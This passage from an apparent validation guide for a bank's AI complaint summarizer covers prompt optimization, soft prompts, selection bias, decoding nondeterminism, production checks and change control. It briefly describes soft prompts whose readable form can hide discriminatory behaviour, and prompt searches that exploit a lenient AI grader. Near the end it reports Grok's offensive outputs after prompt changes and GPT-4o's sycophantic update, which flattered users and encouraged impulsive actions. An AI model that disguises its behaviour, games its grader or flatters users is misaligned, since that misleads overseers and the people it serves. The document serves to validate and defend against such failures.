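GEPA's gains have only partly carried over to newer models. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran it on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. GEPA did not improve either model's score on HotpotQA, where Agrawal and colleagues had seen their largest gain over GRPO. However, their HotpotQA test gave the model the relevant paragraphs, mixed with irrelevant ones, while Agrawal and colleagues'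 system had to search for them, so a better prompt had more to improve.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, offer a more general explanation. They split the variation in candidate prompts' scores into two parts:

variance of scores = variance from random responses + variance from real differences between prompts

GEPA improved the results on IFBench, where the real differences between prompts were larger than the noise, but it did not help on AIME, where the noise was larger. Adding more AIME problems made the search harder, because different problems favored different prompts and the differences averaged out. Training on two problems, which the researchers chose because they separated good prompts from bad ones, produced a prompt that also worked on other reasoning benchmarks. So a handful of examples can be enough to find a good prompt, although they are too few to measure its pass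 rate.

### Soft prompts

A language model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put additional vectors in front of the input's embeddings and trained only those:

model input = [P; X]

Here X has one row per input token, and P, the soft prompt, has one row per added vector. Training works as in fine-tuning, except that each step changes only P.

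A soft prompt of 20 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, has this many trained values:

20 × 4,096 = 81,920

The soft prompt has fewer trainable weights than the 131,072 that LoRA at rank 16 adds to a single matrix of the same width. Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.3, which is 600 times the summarizer's rate. A validator therefore can't judge a soft prompt's learning rate by what is normal for LoRA.

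With an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, soft prompts matched full fine-tuning on a group of language-understanding tasks, but they did worse with smaller models. The reported scores may be slightly too high because they come from the same development sets used to decide when to stop training. Using more than 20 vectors in the prompt usually improved results only marginally.

People sometimes try to read a soft prompt by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. Lester and colleagues could often recognize the category names they had used as starting values, but otherwise they did not find the learned prompts interpretable.

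Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that such a reading can be entirely misleading. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, with a second term in the loss that pulled the vectors toward a text of the researchers' choosing:

Loss = task loss + γ × distance between P and the chosen text

One study trained soft prompts to stay close to 62 chosen texts that had nothing to do with the tasks. On four of the five tasks, the readable text nearest to the soft prompt overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, while accuracy fell by no more than 2% relative to an unconstrained soft prompt. On the fifth, the overlap was 86% and the loss 2.3%. One soft prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest text was an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Soft prompts pulled toward a true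 description of the task did no better than those pulled toward irrelevant text.

This is possible because infinitely many vectors have the same nearest token, and the model can respond differently to each. The experiments used old models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but the effect was stronger in larger models. On one task, the loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest model to 0.2% in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a vendor could show customers a harmless reading of a soft prompt that makes a model discriminate when ranking résumés. Work on readable soft prompts has continued, and *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) cites an attempt from 2025. Until a method's readings reliably predict the model's behavior, validators should disregard them.

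They can test what the soft prompt does instead:

- Run the held-out transcripts with the soft prompt and again without it, to measure what it contributes.
- Repeat the before-and-after probes and the extra runs with new seeds that a fine-tuned model needs.
- Compare summaries of altered transcripts, as in the test for bias, but change the outcome as well as the customer's name.
- Confirm that production loads the approved file, as with a LoRA adapter, and the exact foundation model to which training fitted the vectors.

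These tests can still miss a fault that affects only a small group of customers. If a written prompt performs about as well, the bank should prefer it, because reviewers can read it.

### Grid, random and adaptive sweeps

A hyper-parameter sweep trains the model repeatedly with different settings. In a grid search, developers list a few values for each setting and train with every combination. A grid of four learning rates, three batch sizes and two ranks takes 24 runs but tests only four learning rates.

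A random search draws each setting from a range, so 24 runs can test 24 learning rates. That is usually a better use of the runs when one setting matters much more than the others, as the learning rate does for the summarizer. Developers should draw learning rates on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.0001 to 0.001 gets as many tries as the range from 0.001 to 0.01. If one-twentieth of the search space gives good results, the chance that at least one of *n* random runs lands in it is:

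1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 71% for 24 runs and 95% for 59.

An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose what to try next. One common method divides past trials into better and worse groups, then proposes settings more typical of the better group. MIPROv2 applies this method to prompts. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, MIPROv2 generated 18 instructions and 18 sets of worked examples, giving 324 possible pairs for a single prompt. An adaptive search can need fewer runs, but a lucky early score can draw later trials toward mediocre settings. The validator needs a record of the trials in the order they ran to see whether this happened.

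Having people mark 300 summaries for each of 24 training runs would cost $72,000. Developers can instead compare learning rates and batch sizes by development loss, and have people mark summaries from only the best few runs. O'Neill and colleagues found development loss a reasonable guide for one model and task. This shortcut is less reliable for prompts. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *GFLOWPO* that the probability a model gave to the correct training answers was only weakly related to test accuracy for most of their tasks, so their search counted correct answers instead.

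For summaries, a prompt search will probably need an AI grader to judge the output. The search then favors prompts whose summaries the grader passes, including those it passes by mistake. The grader calibrated earlier passed 30% of bad summaries. If those are mostly fluent summaries that leave something out, the search will tend to find prompts that produce more like them. People should therefore check the summaries from the final prompt, even if the grader scored it highly.

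### The best of twenty scores

All these searches need a held-out set because the winner's score usually reflects luck as well as quality. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this luck biases a chosen prompt's score even though the model's weights never change.

Suppose 20 candidate prompts all have a true pass rate of 90%, and each one runs on its own 300 transcripts. The standard error of each score is:

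√(0.9 × 0.1/300) ≈ 1.73 percentage points

The scores roughly follow a bell curve around 90%. The highest of 20 draws lies below a given point only if all 20 do, which has probability Φ(*z*)²⁰, where Φ(*z*) is the chance that one draw falls below *z* standard errors. Averaging over this distribution puts the highest draw 1.87 standard errors above the mean:

expected best score = 90% + 1.87 × 1.73 ≈ 93.2%

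The winner therefore appears to beat the others by more than three points when all the prompts are equally good. The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Expected best score if all are truly 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% |
| 5 | 92.0% |
| 10 | 92.7% |
| 20 | 93.2% |
| 50 | 93.9% |
| 100 | 94.3% |

Giummarra et al. and *The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) both use a quicker formula, √(2 ln *k*) standard errors for *k* candidates. For 20 candidates it gives 2.45 standard errors, or 94.2%, so it overstates the effect here.

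Developers normally run every candidate on the same 300 transcripts, which makes the effect smaller. As with the five rewordings, an easy or hard set of calls moves all the scores together, so this part of the luck doesn't help one candidate beat another. Only the remaining luck affects who wins. If the correlation between two candidates' marks is 0.5, the calculation becomes:

90% + 1.87 × 1.73 × √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 92.3%

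A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for similar prompts, since the average disagreement among those rewordings corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. The effect would disappear if all the candidates gave identical results.

Real candidates also differ in quality. Suppose their true pass rates average 90% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The luck that separates them on shared transcripts has a standard deviation of 1.22 points, so the share of the winner's lead that is real is, on average:

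1² / (1² + 1.22²) ≈ 40%

The winning prompt would score about 93.0% and have a true rate of about 91.2%. It would be better than the average candidate, but by less than the difference in their scores.

### Overfitting in published prompt searches

Giummarra and colleagues checked how much luck could have contributed to the gains from four of their searches. For each example, they took the difference in score between the chosen prompt and the starting prompt, then subtracted the average gain. They randomly flipped the signs of these differences to simulate as many candidates as the real search had tried, and kept the best one. They repeated this 20,000 times. SkillOpt, the other optimizer they tested, edits a document of instructions placed before the model's input. The gains are in points on the score each search used.

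| Search with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Candidates | Examples | Typical gain from luck | Gain during search | Gain on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, mathematics | 3 | 100 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, mathematics | 20 | 50 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |

Only the first search had a gain well above what luck would typically produce, and only that gain carried over to held-out data. The simulation is rough because it treats the candidates as independent, when each one grew out of earlier ones. A large gain during the search also doesn't guarantee a gain on held-out data. In a later run with Qwen, SkillOpt raised the HotpotQA score from 62.0 to 77.6 during the search but lowered the held-out score by 3.2 points.

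Other results are more encouraging. The 17 edited prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* gained an average of 7.9 points during the search and 5.2 on test data, about two-thirds as much. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a search on only 24 tasks raised the score on 500 held-out tasks from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was larger during the search, and the study attributes the difference to choosing on a small sample with a noisy judge. Agrawal and colleagues report that scores fell less between the selection and test sets with GEPA's instructions than with earlier methods.

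Search scores are a weak guide to how the candidates rank. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) retested up to 13 prompts from each of 35 searches. The median correlation between search scores and held-out scores was 0.20, and the chosen prompt beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points. Each retest used only 80 examples, and noise from the small sample would also lower the correlation.

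With very few training examples, a search may not be worth running. Cho and colleagues compared optimizers on six text-classification tasks with small training sets. A plain prompt with worked examples averaged 72.8%, and four of the optimizers scored below it. GEPA averaged 75.2% and their own method 78.7%. Their method counters overfitting by favoring prompts that a language model scores as plausible text.

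### Generalization bounds

A generalization bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a chosen prompt could be on new data. Li and Long's simplest bound covers the average gap after choosing among *M* prompts on *k* shared examples:

average gap ≤ √(ln *M* / 2*k*)

For 20 prompts and 300 transcripts, the bound is 7.1 points. The estimates above were 2.3 to 3.2 points, but they assumed a pass rate of 90%, while the bound covers any pass rate. The bound assumes that the developers fixed the 300 transcripts in advance. Li and Long prove that if developers can also choose which examples count, they can make the reported error almost zero however bad the prompt is. A developer who drops "unfair" transcripts after seeing the scores is choosing which examples count, so the validator should ask for the original list.

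In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) derive a bound on a prompt's error on new data. The bound is tighter for prompts to which a language model assigns high probability, because a short, natural prompt has less room to fit chance patterns in the training data than a long, peculiar one. They searched for prompts that detect hate speech, using 150 to 300 examples. A search for accuracy alone chose a long definition with a training error of 8.7% and a test error of 14.1%. A search that minimized the bound chose "Is this hate speech?", with a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 11.2%. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlapped, so the second prompt may not be better.

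The bound guaranteed only that the second prompt's error was below 47%. A held-out set is far more informative for a validator. A bound can still show that a large improvement is real. Li and Long tested 64 prompt recipes for sorting banking queries. With 64 or 128 examples, depending on the model, their best method almost always guaranteed a lower error than a prompt without examples.

Neither a bound nor an ordinary held-out set shows how a prompt will perform if the calls change. According to *TextReg* (2026), an optimized prompt can do well on held-out examples from the same source but worse on related tasks. Such prompts have often grown longer by accumulating narrow instructions, such as a rule that applies to one kind of card fee. The validator can test the summarizer on calls from a later month, or on calls about a product that was absent from the search.

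### Making stability part of the search

Developers can also have the search favor prompts that give the same results when reworded. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, scored each candidate on:

0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate

The flip rate is how often paraphrasing the prompt changes an answer. Compared with a search for accuracy alone, this lowered the flip rate in eight of nine combinations of model and medical task. The most extreme case was Llama-4 Maverick on a yes-or-no task, where the flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6% but accuracy also fell, from 63.3% to 52.7%.

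A model that always answers "yes" never flips, so a low flip rate means little without the accuracy. The study used only 50 examples and three seeds for each combination, and it calculated its final scores on the same examples it used for the search. For the summarizer, it would be safer to set a minimum pass rate first and favor the more stable prompts only among those that reach it.

### Two finalists on the held-out set

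Suppose a search finds two good prompts, A and B, and the developers use the development set to choose A. They record that choice before anyone scores either prompt on the 500 held-out transcripts. The validator then runs both prompts on those transcripts to check the claim that A is better.

A and B have the same result on 470 of the 500 transcripts. Of the other 30, A passes 20 and B passes 10, so A leads by 10 transcripts, or 2 percentage points.

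If the prompts were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The exact version of McNemar's test adds up the chances of 20 or more heads in 30 tosses and doubles the total to allow for a lead in either direction:

*p* = 2 × [C(30,20) + C(30,21) + … + C(30,30)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.10

C(30,20) is the number of ways to get 20 heads in 30 tosses. The shorter formula used earlier gives a p-value of 0.07, but the exact test is safer with so few disagreements. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points, so A may well be better, but the bank has not shown that it is.

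The bank can still deploy A if it meets the required pass rate, even if it doesn't beat B. The validator should read the 30 disagreements for serious errors. If B is shorter, easier to read or more stable, the developers have little reason to insist on A. But switching to B because of these results would turn the held-out set into a development set. With only two candidates, choosing the winner this way would inflate its score by less than half a point on average, but repeated rounds of revising and retesting would inflate it much more. The bank can easily collect a fresh held-out set, though marking 500 summaries costs about $5,000.

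### What to request from the developers

- The number of trials, including failed and abandoned ones. Twenty prompts tried by hand inflate the best score just as much as 20 tried by software.
- The search range for each setting, or the starting prompts and the instructions given to the model that rewrote them.
- Every candidate with its score, in order. Zehle and colleagues' software can write these to a file automatically.
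- The tuning effort for each rejected option, in trials and in staff time.
- Evidence that the held-out set was untouched, such as access logs and the date of the first score. It is better still if the validators keep the set themselves.

The summarizer's record includes no search for a better prompt. The developers tuned the fine-tuned model's learning rate and number of epochs but tried only one version of the written prompt they rejected. Luck from the extra trials could account for two or three points of the fine-tuned model's eight-point lead, and a better prompt might have narrowed it by more. In Bo and colleagues' experiments, prompt optimization added at least nine points on every task, although it started from weaker prompts than the bank's.

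The validator should ask the developers to run GEPA on the untuned model, with the same 300 development transcripts, before the bank accepts an extra $51,000 for fine-tuning. Model calls should cost little, since GEPA's runs with GPT-4.1 Mini on all six of Agrawal and colleagues' tasks cost $86 in total. Paying people to mark the 300 summaries from the best prompt would cost $3,000. If 270 of them pass, against 273 for the fine-tuned model, the bank could meet its requirement without fine-tuning, so there would be no training run to validate. It would need a fresh held-out set to confirm this.

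## Reviewing decoding settings and repeatability

Decoding settings control how the software picks each token. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want these settings justified whether the bank fine-tunes a model or only prompts it. Justifying them has become harder because several vendors no longer let developers set the temperature, and because a model can write different summaries of the same call even when every setting stays the same.

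### Temperature, top-p, length limits and seeds

Temperature, *T*, divides every raw score before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(score*ᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(score*ⱼ*/*T*)

For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, this gives:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

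At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the most probable token.

Lowering the temperature reduces random errors but makes errors that the model favors more frequent. Suppose the summarizer is choosing the word for a complaint's outcome, and the model assigns a probability of 90% to "refused" and 10% to "refunded". If the bank did refuse, a random draw at temperature 1 gets the outcome wrong in one summary in ten, on average. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 9:1 to 81:1, so the error rate falls to 1.2%. At temperature 0 the error disappears. But if the model assigns 55% to "refunded", temperature 0 makes the summary wrong every time.

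Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software selects tokens from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches *p*, then draws among those. With top-p at 0.9, the first two tokens in the top row of the table total 91%, which is enough, and their chances become 73% and 27%. Firebase, Google's app-development platform, lists a default of 0.95 for Gemini models, which would keep all three tokens. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens.

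The output-length limit stops the model after a set number of tokens, even if the output is incomplete. A limit of 150 tokens would cut off many of the bank's 200-token summaries, often before the part about what happens next.

A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers used in the draws. In the top row, a number below 0.665 selects the first token, and one between 0.665 and 0.910 selects the second. These boundaries depend on the model's probabilities, which the seed does not fix. If the probabilities shift slightly, a number close to a boundary can select a different token.

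For the summarizer, temperature 0 is easy to justify because staff gain nothing from varied summaries. Developers should still run the development set at one higher temperature, since the effect of temperature differs between models. In *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a test of models as stock traders, DeepSeek-V3.2 was more profitable and more consistent at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Temperature made little difference to GPT-5.2 or Grok 4.1 Fast, whose trades varied from run to run at any setting.

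### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. A language model adds long lists of numbers to generate each token. If the two most probable tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can swap their ranking, and the model then continues from a different token.

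The order of the additions changes mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software adds numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no user can see or control. A common explanation is that a graphics processor runs many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that this is mostly wrong, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result.

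Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so outputs that differ in wording may still agree on the facts.

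The remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that, over 50 trials with another serving program, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a test, while the deterministic mode always produced only one.

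The bank runs the summarizer on its own servers, so it can install such software, and at 2,000 calls a week it can tolerate the slowdown. A bank that rents a model generally has to accept the vendor's software. Even the deterministic version can give different results if the processor or software version changes.

### Repeatability in financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five models 16 times on each of three financial tasks. These are the shares of runs with identical output at temperature 0:

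| Model | Questions about company filings | Client-message summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Serving software is a more likely cause of poor repeatability than model size. Thinking Machines made a model of 235 billion parameters fully repeatable by changing only the serving software. Khatchadourian and Franco's conclusion that large models are inherently less repeatable therefore doesn't follow, though they use it to recommend models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. A bank that chose a small model for this reason could lose accuracy to gain repeatability that it can get by changing its serving software.

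The perfect scores also call for some caution, because 16 identical runs out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as 81%. The summaries were short messages with required fields and a fixed disclaimer, which are easier to reproduce than an account of a rambling phone call.

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) examined 2,957 runs of AI agents on made-up compliance alerts and data errors. On the alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in every run for 82% of cases. Its actions could differ even when its decisions matched. Given a record with a negative trade price, Sonnet chose to quarantine it in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a person in only one.

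Two faults in the record-keeping matter as much as the results. The logs listed a temperature of 0 for the Claude models, although the software never sent them a temperature. When the software couldn't find a decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default, so some of the agreement may have come from those defaults. A validator should ask to see the request sent to the model and the raw output.

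### Models with a reasoning-effort setting instead

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and vendors increasingly let developers set the amount of reasoning instead of the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none". That setting is available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so developers can't set the temperature of those two.

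Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5 states that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error. Claude Fable 5.1 also rejects non-default values, according to LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many vendors' models. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* explains that the model ignores custom values for these settings. This is riskier for a bank than an error, because a specification file could record a temperature of 0 that has never had any effect. According to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, that model has a thinking level, which is "medium" by default.

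Developers who run an open-weight model themselves, as the summarizer's developers do, can still choose every setting. If the vendor of a rented model does not let the bank set the temperature, that fully explains why the bank did not choose one. The bank should then justify its choices for the remaining settings, which are reasoning effort and the output-length limit. It should also measure how much the output varies, since it can no longer reduce the variation by lowering the temperature.

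Raising the effort level does not always help. Anthropic reports that the maximum level can improve results on the hardest tasks but can bring diminishing returns and overthinking on simpler ones. OpenAI advises starting GPT-6.1 Terra at medium and going higher only if the improvement is worth the time and tokens. This is general advice from companies that charge for the extra tokens, and it doesn't cover repeatability. The nearest evidence on stability comes from *Brittlebench*, where step-by-step reasoning did little to make Claude more robust.

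Developers should therefore run the development set at two or three effort levels and record the pass rate, the agreement between repeated runs, and the cost. At the $20 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, each extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call would cost the bank about $2,080 a year. Developers should also set the chosen level explicitly in every request. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* notes that the default is now medium, down from high on Opus 5, and that the newer model tends to think more at the same level.

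The length limit needs the same attention. On Claude models it covers the reasoning as well as the answer, so the reasoning could use up a 400-token limit before a 200-token summary begins. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, found that some of Phi-4-Reasoning's apparent failures in mathematics came from missing final answers rather than wrong ones. A bank should count a missing answer as a failure, as they do.

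### Agreement across repeated runs

If the model's output can't be replicated exactly, the developers can run each transcript through it several times and compare the key facts across the outputs. For a complaint, these are the issues raised, the amounts, the bank's decision and the next step.

Suppose that in five runs on one call, four summaries report that the bank refused a refund and one reports that it promised one. There are several ways to score this:

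- **Unanimity:** no, because one run differs.
- **Pairwise agreement:** 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, or 60%.
- **Agreement with the first run:** 75% if the first run was one of the four, and 0% if it was the odd one out.

The last score depends on luck, so unanimity or pairwise agreement is the better choice. Unanimity becomes less likely with more runs, however. Khatchadourian calculates that if a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. A developer who reports "98% unanimous" must therefore also report the number of runs. In Khatchadourian's results, the models on local servers had eight runs per case and the rented models had three, which makes the rented models look steadier by comparison.

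Repeated runs also provide the baseline that was missing from the test of five prompt wordings. If the verdicts on 30 transcripts change across five runs of the approved prompt alone, about a third of the 90 changes in that test would have happened without any rewording.

### Semantic entropy

Comparing facts is simple when the output has a field for each. In free text, ten summaries may express one outcome in ten ways. For output that a bank can't reproduce exactly, Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend measuring the uncertainty, and cite 2023 work by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, who proposed semantic entropy. The method first groups the outputs by meaning, usually by having a model check whether each of two statements implies the other. It then measures how widely the outputs are spread across the groups:

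semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(group) × ln *p*(group)

Take ten summaries of one call, each describing the outcome in different words. Seven mean that the bank refused a refund, two that it will review the case, and one that it paid:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

If all ten meant the same thing, the result would be 0. Without the grouping, ten different wordings would give ln 10, or about 2.30, even if they all meant the same thing.

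The result is only as reliable as the grouping. "The bank will refund the fee" and "the bank may refund the fee" look similar, but the difference would matter to a customer, so people should check a sample of the groups. The method also works better on one fact at a time than on whole summaries, which nearly always differ somewhere. If the software is fully deterministic, all ten summaries will be identical and the entropy will be zero, however unsure the model is. To avoid this, developers can generate the ten test summaries at temperature 1 while keeping production at 0.

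A model can also be consistently wrong. Manik and Wang found that in their prepared copy of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test, the correct answer to all 500 questions was option A. A model that always chose A would have been perfectly repeatable and scored 100%. After they shuffled the options, the same model would have scored 23.8%. The summarizer could similarly learn from its training examples to write "refunded" whenever an employee sounds sympathetic, and both measures would then show perfect stability.

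The developers can find out how many errors the measures miss by comparing them with the marks people have already given. These figures, for five runs on each held-out transcript, are illustrative:

| | Summary passed | Summary failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome in all five runs | 440 | 35 |
| Outcome varied | 10 | 15 |

The outcome varied for 25 calls, and 60% of their summaries had failed, so sending those calls to a person is well worth the time. But 35 of the 50 failures were stable, and a reviewer could find them only by reading the transcripts.

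### Comparing development with production

The 90% pass rate comes from the developers' environment. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that production may give different output for the same prompt and settings, and suggest that validators test this themselves. For the summarizer, they could proceed as follows:

1. **Compare the two set-ups.** Check the weights, adapter, prompt, settings, numerical precision, serving software and processors. Take production's settings from a captured request, because programs in between can translate or drop them.
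2. **Run the 500 held-out transcripts in production three times,** including at busy hours. Khatchadourian and Franco cite an incident in which a miscompiled sampling program caused anomalies in Claude's output only at certain batch sizes, which a quiet test server might never have reached.
3. **Keep every attempt.** If production retries a failed request, the log should show both the failure and the retry.
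4. **Find the differences.** Software can set aside summaries that match the development version word for word. People mark the rest without knowing which environment produced them.
5. **Apply an acceptance rule written in advance.**

Reusing the held-out set is safe here because nobody is choosing between versions. If 120 summaries from the first production run differ from the development version, marking them takes 20 hours and costs $1,200.

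Khatchadourian and Franco's checks flag any change in cited sources and any number that changes by more than 5%. Matching sources is a good rule for answers based on documents. The 5% tolerance is too loose for complaints, since a customer promised $100 should not read $104, so the rule below requires exact amounts. Its thresholds are a matter of judgment, and the results are illustrative.

| Check | Requirement | Result |
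|---|---|---|
| Files and settings in production | Same as approved | Same |
| Missing or cut-off summaries | None | None |
| Wrong decision or amount that development got right | None | None |
| Production pass rate | Lower end of 95% interval at least 85% | 448 of 500, lower end 86.6% |
| Change from development | Lower end of 95% interval no worse than −3 points | −0.4 points, lower end −2.0 |
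| Same outcome in all three runs | At least 95% of transcripts | 484 of 500 (96.8%) |

The fifth line uses only the transcripts whose results differed between environments. Nine passed in development but failed in production, and seven did the reverse, so the standard error of the change is about √16/500, or 0.8 percentage points.

One wrong amount in production should delay the release until someone finds the cause. The validator can rerun that call ten times in each environment. If the error turns up occasionally in both, it is a weakness of the model and belongs in the count of serious errors. If it appears only in production, the pattern of the other differences may point to the fault:

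| Pattern in production | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Nearly every summary differs, and more fail | The adapter or the approved prompt did not load |
| Only long calls fail | A shorter limit on input or output |
| Differences appear only at busy hours | Batching, or a fault at certain batch sizes |
| Output varies much more between runs | The software dropped or ignored the temperature |
| Names and amounts are garbled | Production prepares the transcript differently |

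The bank should also store each summary that staff read, along with the request that produced it. If a customer disputes a decision a year later, the bank will need the text the employee saw, and regenerating the summary may give different text.

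## Controlling changes after approval

The summarizer's production tests cover one combination of foundation model, adapter, prompt and settings. Because these parts interact, passing the tests provides little evidence about any other combination. Five prompts with the same meaning scored from 84% to 91% on the same weights. An approval should therefore name the exact combination and be suspended when any part changes, until someone decides how much retesting the change needs.

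Bank staff can change most of the parts. Developers edit the prompt or retrain the model, engineers upgrade the serving software, and the complaints team updates the refund policy that the software inserts. A vendor can also replace the model behind a name, change a default setting or retire a version.

### Changes a vendor makes

Developers call a vendor's model by name. Some names refer to a fixed snapshot, while others are aliases that the vendor can point at a newer model. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) records dated snapshot names for OpenAI's models but reports that Anthropic and Google did not expose such names. An undated name may still refer to a fixed model, so the validator should ask the vendor in writing whether the weights, default settings or serving software can change while the name stays the same.

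Little has been published on how far hosted models drift. Dingler cites an older result in which GPT-4's accuracy on one task fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June 2023 version. A user who could stay on the March version would have avoided that drop until the vendor retired that version. More recently, Kim and colleagues warned against comparing the results they collected from hosted models in May and September 2026, because the models had drifted.

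A bank that rents a model can watch for this by running the same 50 transcripts every day and comparing the key facts in the summaries with a stored reference. If two of the 50 differ on a normal day, an alarm set at seven would go off by chance about once a year. If a vendor's change raised the usual number from two to ten, the alarm would have a 90% chance of catching it on the first day. It would probably miss a small decline.

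Vendors eventually retire even fixed model versions. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affected Tursio, whose search product runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k, but only three months for its replacement, GPT-4.5-preview. Because notice periods vary this much, a bank's contract should set a minimum notice period and provide for a fixed version and a period when both the old and new models are available.

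### Grok's prompt changes

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, someone changed its prompt to dictate a response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the change was unauthorized and bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI then published its prompts, added checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) notes that xAI had already blamed an employee for an unapproved prompt change in February 2025.

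Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a July update to code upstream of Grok had added old instructions to the bot's input. The update was live for 16 hours, and Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies. By testing the instructions separately, xAI traced the behavior to lines directing Grok to be blunt even if it caused offense, match the tone of the post, and reply like a human. The company deleted the added instructions, replayed the posts that had triggered the bad replies, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

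xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also changed Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. Either way, reviewing edits to the prompt file would not have caught instructions that other software added later. A bank needs to check the text the model actually receives.

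A model's behavior can also change when its prompt and weights do not. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said that Grok 4, when asked its surname, searched the internet and found a viral meme about its July posts. xAI changed the prompt again in response. If the summarizer retrieves documents, the bank should record which version of each one it used.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

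OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update, which finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

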